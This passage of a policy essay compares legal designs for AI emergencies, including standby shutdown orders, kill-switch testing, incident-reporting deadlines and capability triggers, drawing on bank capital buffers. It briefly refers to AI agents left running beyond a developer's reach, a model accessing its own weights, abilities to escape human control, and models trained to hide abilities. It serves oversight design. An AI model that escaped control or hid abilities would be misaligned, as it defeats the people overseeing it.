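With these invented figures, waiting for a judge is best if fewer than about one request in ten is justified. Above that, it is better to let officials act at once but require them to defend the order in court within a week. American surveillance law already works this way in emergencies. The attorney general can authorise a wiretap against a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days.

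A one-week limit on provisional orders partly addresses the concerns of both sides. People who expect officials to abuse the power think a small share of orders would be justified, and if they are right, a judge should review each order before it takes effect. People who fear a fast-moving attack can't accept three days of damage while waiting for a judge. The one-week limit reduces the harm an abusive official can do to about a sixth of what 45 days would allow. The FRONTIER Act could adopt this limit by letting the court in Washington review provisional orders, which the bill now forbids.

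Being taken offline for a week can still punish a company, and the threat of it may be enough to make the company change what its models say. Written reasons help because a pretext is harder to defend on paper. The FRONTIER Act requires every order to state at least a preliminary basis, and the Secretary must send Congress a copy of the order within three days.

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would also stop the government from bypassing the new power. Under the FRONTIER Act, no official, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through section 8. An order like June's would be unenforceable if such a risk was a substantial part of the reason for it. Officials could try to avoid the rule by giving a different reason, such as keeping advanced technology from China, and the developer would then have to prove the real reason.

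### What has to exist before the emergency

An official can't use a standby power against a danger that nobody has reported. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do, or whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and an emergency power in Canberra would have been useless throughout that time.

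The FRONTIER Act relies partly on the licensed organisations that check the largest developers, which must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an organisation can see the developer's unredacted records at any time, and the bill protects it from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so it has less reason to soften its conclusions. Anthropic's draft has a 72-hour rule too, but CNA reports that the 72 hours would start when the evaluators completed their assessment. They should start when the evaluators find the danger, because otherwise evaluators who found it in the first week of a two-month assessment could lawfully keep it to themselves for seven more weeks.

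Section 8 has no delayed start, so the Secretary could issue orders from the day the FRONTIER Act became law. But no licensed organisation could make a referral until the licensing rules existed, which might take nearly two years. Smaller frontier developers would never have a licensed organisation, although section 8 would apply to them. In both cases, the government would depend on developers' own incident reports.

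The Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, so a report could have arrived as late as 4 August, 24 days after the first commands on Hugging Face's servers. Officials deciding whether to use an emergency power need a short warning within a day or so, and the full account can reasonably follow within 15 days.

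They also need a way to carry out the order. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, points out that no rule requires developers of powerful models to be able to intervene when one misbehaves. With the June order, the government wanted to cut off some users, but the company could only cut off all of them, so Americans with no connection to the danger lost access. A FRONTIER Act order could likewise apply to particular people or uses, but a developer can't carry it out that precisely if its software can't distinguish them from others.

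The standby powers are the Kill Switch Act's best feature. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users in general, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use. The Secretary would also have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. That last option matters for a hospital or power company that depends on a model, because a sudden shutdown could cause another emergency. Customers would have to prepare too. In June, National Law Review advised companies to look for Fable 5 hidden in internal tools and sales platforms, which suggests that many didn't know where they were using it.

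But the bill doesn't require anyone to test these mechanisms. Its shutdown standards would be voluntary, and inspectors would check whether a shutdown had worked only after ordering one. Suppose a fault disables the switch once every two years on average and stays hidden until the next test. With yearly tests, the switch would be broken about 21% of the time. Quarterly tests would cut that to 6%, and monthly tests to 2%. American nuclear plants start their emergency generators about once a month to catch hidden faults like this.

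A realistic drill would also include the company's staff, because those who notice a problem have to reach someone with the authority to stop the model, and at OpenAI in the early summer of 2026 they didn't. An official could send an unannounced practice order and time how long the company took to stop a test copy of a model, identify the affected customers and confirm that it had finished.

Agents make a shutdown order harder to carry out, because a developer can stop a model on its own computers and still not know what the agents have left running elsewhere. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a proposed Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal standards institute would develop methods to discover agents, verify who built them and monitor what they do. Without such methods, an order to shut down every agent of a certain kind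 would depend on the developer's records.

A shutdown order doesn't work on copies of a model that the developer doesn't control. A FRONTIER Act order would cover modified versions of a suspended model and later models trained largely on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. A thief abroad would ignore it, and so would thousands of people who had already downloaded the weights. The Kill Switch Act treats a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as loss of control, which is early enough only if the model hasn't yet sent them anywhere. Developers therefore have to secure the weights before an emergency, under an ordinary duty with its own date or trigger.

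## Combining dates, triggers and standby powers

An emergency order can stop a model, but training testers to notice the danger and building protection for the model's weights take months or years, so a standby power needs ordinary duties alongside it. The FRONTIER Act combines dates, a compute threshold, spending tiers and an emergency power. But it lets large developers set their own risk thresholds, and the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no official finding that would trigger a fixed set of safeguards.

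### A law in five layers

Suppose Congress passed this law in early 2027:

> 1. The AI Security Office opens on 1 July 2027, and the companies in paragraph 2 pay for it. From that day, any company that trains general-purpose AI models must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours of discovering it.
> 2. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or spent more than $1 billion on AI development in the past year, must let the Office test its best models every three months, including those it uses only internally. The Office may add a company if the Office has reason to think that the company's models are as capable.
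> 3. If the Office finds that a model gives novices more than a 5% chance of making a biological weapon, the developer must prepare strong safeguards. If the chance is above 10%, the safeguards must be working within 90 days. A schedule sets separate levels for cyberattacks and for escaping human control.
> 4. By 1 January 2029, and every year after that, the Office must publish a yes or no for each danger. If it publishes nothing, the answer counts as yes until it publishes a no.
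> 5. If a model poses a serious danger that can't wait for a finding, the Secretary of Commerce may restrict it at once, but must defend the order before a judge within seven days.

Paragraph 1 uses a date because its duties cost little and because no one can notice a trigger until testers are at work. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft would have given the federal AI testing centre $300 million over three years. At that rate, running the Office until the start of 2042 would cost about $1.5 billion, not much more than the damage from one incident at the level the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also urges governments to build up regulatory capacity quickly.

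Compute and spending then determine whom the Office tests. Because either one is enough, the Office can test a company that spends heavily on many small models, which the FRONTIER Act would miss. The last sentence of paragraph 2 covers a small firm that distils a dangerous model cheaply. Only a capability finding triggers the expensive safeguards. The 5% warning level gives developers time to do most of the nine months of work before the 90 days begin.

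Paragraph 4 sets a long-stop date for a decision, and safeguards start on that date only if officials fail to decide. Paragraph 5 covers the months between a capability's arrival and the start of the safeguards.

### Five designs and three arrival dates

We can compare this law with four simpler ones using the same three arrival dates as before: 1 January of 2028, 2032 or 2042. Each year without safeguards that society needs still adds 10 penalty points. Each needless year of strong safeguards adds 5, and each needless year of reports, tests and staff adds 1.

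Quarterly tests detect a new ability six weeks after it appears, on average. If a finding takes six more weeks and the 90 days follow, the combined law's safeguards arrive about half a year after the ability appears. Under the standby-only law, they arrive after a year, because officials take three months to hear of the danger, about as long as Australia waited for news of the Medicare breach, and developers then need nine months to build safeguards.

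| Design | In force when the danger arrives | 2028 | 2032 | 2042 | Spent before arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date only: safeguards from 1 January 2030 | Nothing in 2028, safeguards in the other cases | 2 years late | 2 years early | 12 years early | 0, 10 or 60 |
| Compute only: safeguards above 10^26 FLOP | Safeguards | ½ year early | 4½ years early | 14½ years early | 2.5, 22.5 or 72.5 |
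| Capability only | Nothing | ½ year late | ½ year late | ½ year late | 0 |
| Standby only | Power to stop a model | 1 year late | 1 year late | 1 year late | 0 |
| Combined | Reports, tests and power to stop a model | ½ year late | ½ year late | ½ year late | 0.5, 4.5 or 14.5 |

With the harm from lateness added, the average loss over the three dates is 30 for the date-only law, 32.5 for compute, 5 for capability, 10 for standby and 11.5 for the combined law. If everything works, the capability-only law is clearly best.

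But that law doesn't fund testers or give anyone access to the models. If officials miss the danger and impose safeguards four years late, the loss is 40. The reports and tests in the combined law cost 6.5 on average, and each percentage point they take off the chance of a miss saves 0.35, so they are worth having if they reduce that chance by about 19 points or more.

The earlier estimate of a 27% miss rate assumed a 90% chance each that someone could measure the ability in time and that the state could act. Without a funded office, those figures look far too high. If each were 60%, the capability-only law would miss 68% of the time and lose about 29 on average, while the combined law, at the original 27% miss rate, would lose about 21. These numbers are guesses, and someone who trusts developers to test their own models thoroughly could reasonably prefer the cheaper, capability-only law.

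The standby-only row is too harsh in one respect, because an order would stop the most dangerous model while developers built safeguards. It is also too generous, because waiting for harm before issuing an order could take much longer than three months. The AI Kill Switch Act comes close to this design, though it also requires developers to keep a working shutdown mechanism. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes orders that follow when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm", with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying them. As one layer of the combined law, the power is little burden to keep. If orders prevented half of the harm during the half-year lag, they would reduce total harm by 2.5, whichever year the danger came.

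The 2028 case is the hardest for the combined law, because its testers would have had only six months to prepare. If hiring or contracts ran late, the country would rely on incident reports and emergency orders.

### When cyber capability comes first

Different dangerous capabilities may emerge at different times. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks in September 2026, three months after Anthropic judged that its leading model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The two companies use different scales, but one dangerous capability could plausibly emerge some years before another.

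As a fourth case, suppose that AI gains a dangerous cyber ability in 2028, and the abilities to help with biological weapons and to escape human control in 2036. The cyber danger accounts for half the cost of the safeguards and half the harm from lacking them. Under the capability-only law in this case, a single finding of "dangerous capability" starts every safeguard.

| Design | Cyber safeguards | Other safeguards | Total loss |
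|---|---|---|---|
| Date only | 2 years late | 6 years early | 25 |
| Compute only | ½ year early | 8½ years early | 22.5 |
| Capability only, one finding | ½ year late | 7½ years early | 21.3 |
| Standby only | 1 year late | 1 year late | 10 |
| Combined, separate findings | ½ year late | ½ year late | 13.5 |

The combined figure counts every report and test before 2036 as waste, although many of those from 2028 onward would deal with a real cyber danger. Standby powers do well here only because officials learn of both dangers within three months without any reports or tests.

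The single finding loses most of the advantage of a capability trigger. It starts the biological safeguards more than seven years early, and once it has fired, it can't signal when the later dangers arrive. A law keyed to biological weapons alone would not have covered the cyberattacks. Separate findings avoid both problems, though the safeguards they require always overlap somewhat. A developer that secures its weights after a cyber finding has also done much of what a biological finding would require, so starting all the safeguards together wastes less effort than the table suggests.

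An early cyber finding would also show whether the procedure works. The Office would learn how long developers take to comply and which definitions their lawyers challenge, eight years before it had to make a finding about a pandemic weapon.

### What a long wait does

If the danger comes in 2042, a law that does nothing until its trigger is met will have gone unused for more than fourteen years. Evaluators with no findings to make will leave for better-paid jobs at AI companies. Benchmarks will stop distinguishing between models, as METR's tasks already have at the top of their range. A trial with novices stays useful longer because beginners don't improve every year, but the testers still have to keep up with new ways of using a model. Officials who have never issued a finding may not know who has to sign one.

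Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that something essential lapses without anyone noticing, such as a laboratory contract or a developer's agreement to give access. The chance that everything still works after 14½ years is

0.95^14.5 ≈ 48%.

Even if nothing else could go wrong, the capability-only law would then lose about 23 in the 2042 case. The combined law would lose about 21 if a yearly exercise found and repaired whatever had lapsed, so its reports and tests would prevent more loss than they add even in the case with the longest wait. For the exercise, someone could give the testers a model deliberately trained to hide an ability, see whether they find it, and then take a mock finding through every step up to a practice notice to the developer.

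Bank regulators have tried a duty that takes effect only when triggered. Banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. Under international rules from 2010, a national regulator can require extra capital in good times and release it in bad ones, so that banks can keep lending. The main signal for building this "countercyclical capital buffer" was the credit-to-GDP gap, which compares lending, relative to the size of the economy, with its long-run trend.

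When Covid-19 struck in March 2020, about 85 jurisdictions had a legal framework for the buffer, but only 17 had set it above zero, according to *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (Miettinen and Nier, 2025), an International Monetary Fund paper. In many countries the gap had been negative for years because earlier credit booms had raised the trend, and some regulators felt unable to act while it stayed negative. The trigger was designed to detect excessive lending, but the crisis came from a virus, so about four-fifths of the frameworks had no buffer to release.

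In *The Impact of the Countercyclical Capital Buffer on Credit*, Bedayo and Galán (2024) estimated how lending by 170 banks in 25 EU countries responded when regulators raised or released the buffer between late 2013 and the end of 2020. They controlled for bank characteristics, government stimulus and limits on dividends. Releasing the buffer increased lending growth by up to 0.65 percentage points at the banks with the least capital to spare, and the effect lasted about nine months. Raising the buffer reduced lending only briefly, and only at the most constrained banks.

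The buffer's own effect during the pandemic is hard to separate because governments and central banks were also supporting lenders on a huge scale. But the Basel Committee (2022), which sets the international rules, also found that temporary cuts in capital requirements had supported lending. It now backs countries that choose to keep the buffer above zero in normal times. As Miettinen and Nier note, this gives regulators something to release in a crisis with an unexpected cause. Regulators also no longer have to prove that a boom is under way before they start building the buffer.

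The comparison is imperfect because regulators relax the bank rule in an emergency, whereas an AI law would tighten its rules. The closest equivalent to the buffer is the Office's staff, tests and access to models, which officials have to build up beforehand. Given the experience of 2020, the provisions for measuring the danger should be among the few that take effect immediately in a contingent law like Skladany's.

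Some countries without a buffer improvised by relaxing the accounting rules for bad loans, which can hide a bank's true condition. The US government also improvised when it used export controls against a jailbreak.

Dormant laws sometimes work. The EU adopted its Temporary Protection Directive in July 2001, after the wars in the former Yugoslavia, to deal with sudden large arrivals of refugees. It had never been used when Russia invaded Ukraine, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that it had been slated for repeal in 2020. On 2 March 2022 the European Commission proposed activating it, and the Council agreed unanimously two days later, according to PISM's *EU Weighs Lessons of the Temporary Protection Directive*.

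The directive needed no specialist test, and every member state already had officials who issued residence permits. It did need political will, because activation takes a Commission proposal and the votes of at least 15 member states with 65% of the EU's population. ICMPD's *The war in Ukraine and the renaissance of temporary protection* describes failed attempts to use it in 2011 and during the much larger arrivals of 2015 and 2016. A dormant AI law could similarly work within days for one danger after governments had declined to use it for another, which is why the Office is made to answer every year.

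### Where the combined law is weak

A law's layers can take effect in the wrong order. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to publish its safety framework within a year of enactment or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. If the rules on what a framework must contain took 688 days, as estimated earlier, they would appear 323 days after the first frameworks were due. To avoid this, the combined law sets its main levels in the statute, which means that Congress would have to correct them.

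There are also gaps between the layers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The combined law's warning level allows this for the three dangers named in paragraph 3. For any other danger, officials would have only incident reports until the emergency power applied. Letting the Office order modest corrections, such as closer monitoring, would fill that gap, but a vaguely worded power would be easier for developers to challenge in court.

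A developer could also go from below 5% to above 10% between two quarterly tests. It would then have 90 days to do nine months' work, so it would have to withdraw the model for about six months.

Complexity makes a law harder to pass. The Great American AI Act draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none had reached the House floor by 17 September, and the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing. Legislators under pressure could keep the reports and drop the safeguards. But if a court strikes down one layer, the rest can survive, as long as the law provides for that.

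The most awkward weakness is that paragraph 4 brings a forecast back into the law. If the Office publishes nothing, the default from 2029 is "yes", and strong safeguards start at a cost of 5 a year. By the earlier formula, that is worthwhile only if the chance that the danger exists is above one-third, so Congress would be treating the Office's silence as if it made the danger at least that likely. If the danger didn't arrive until 2042 and the Office stayed silent throughout, developers would keep the safeguards for 13 unnecessary years, at a cost of 65. A milder default would need a weaker forecast. If silence started only safeguards that cost 1 a year, such as stricter checks on who can use a model, the threshold would fall to about 9%.

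The yearly deadline also can't prevent a wrong answer. Officials who want to avoid a dispute with a leading company could publish a "no" every January on weak evidence. Requiring them to publish the test results would make that more embarrassing, and outside experts could point out which tests the Office had not run.

### The case for one simple rule

A date-only law can be written in one sentence. Companies can understand it without a lawyer, lobbyists have fewer definitions to weaken, and a small agency can enforce it. However, Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Miettinen and Nier suggest a similarly simple rule for countries that lack the data or staff to manage a bank buffer actively. The buffer would stay at a fixed level in normal times and drop to zero under serious stress.

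The simple rule also does better in the model when safeguards impose little burden. If each needless year counts as a loss of *c*, requiring safeguards from 1 January 2028 gives an average loss of 6*c*. The combined law, with its 27% miss rate, gives an average loss of about 21. The date therefore does better whenever *c* is below 3.5, which means a needless year is less than about a third as bad as a year without protection. Basic security for model weights may meet that condition, but protection against a hostile state's hackers probably doesn't.

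The threshold also depends on how well officials run the more complicated combined law. If that law missed half the time, its loss would be 29, and the simple date would be better for any safeguard costing less than about 4.8 a year. A state legislature with no laboratory and no prospect of hiring evaluators should expect a miss rate at least that high. It could still set a date for incident reports and basic security, which it can enforce with a few lawyers and an inbox checked daily.
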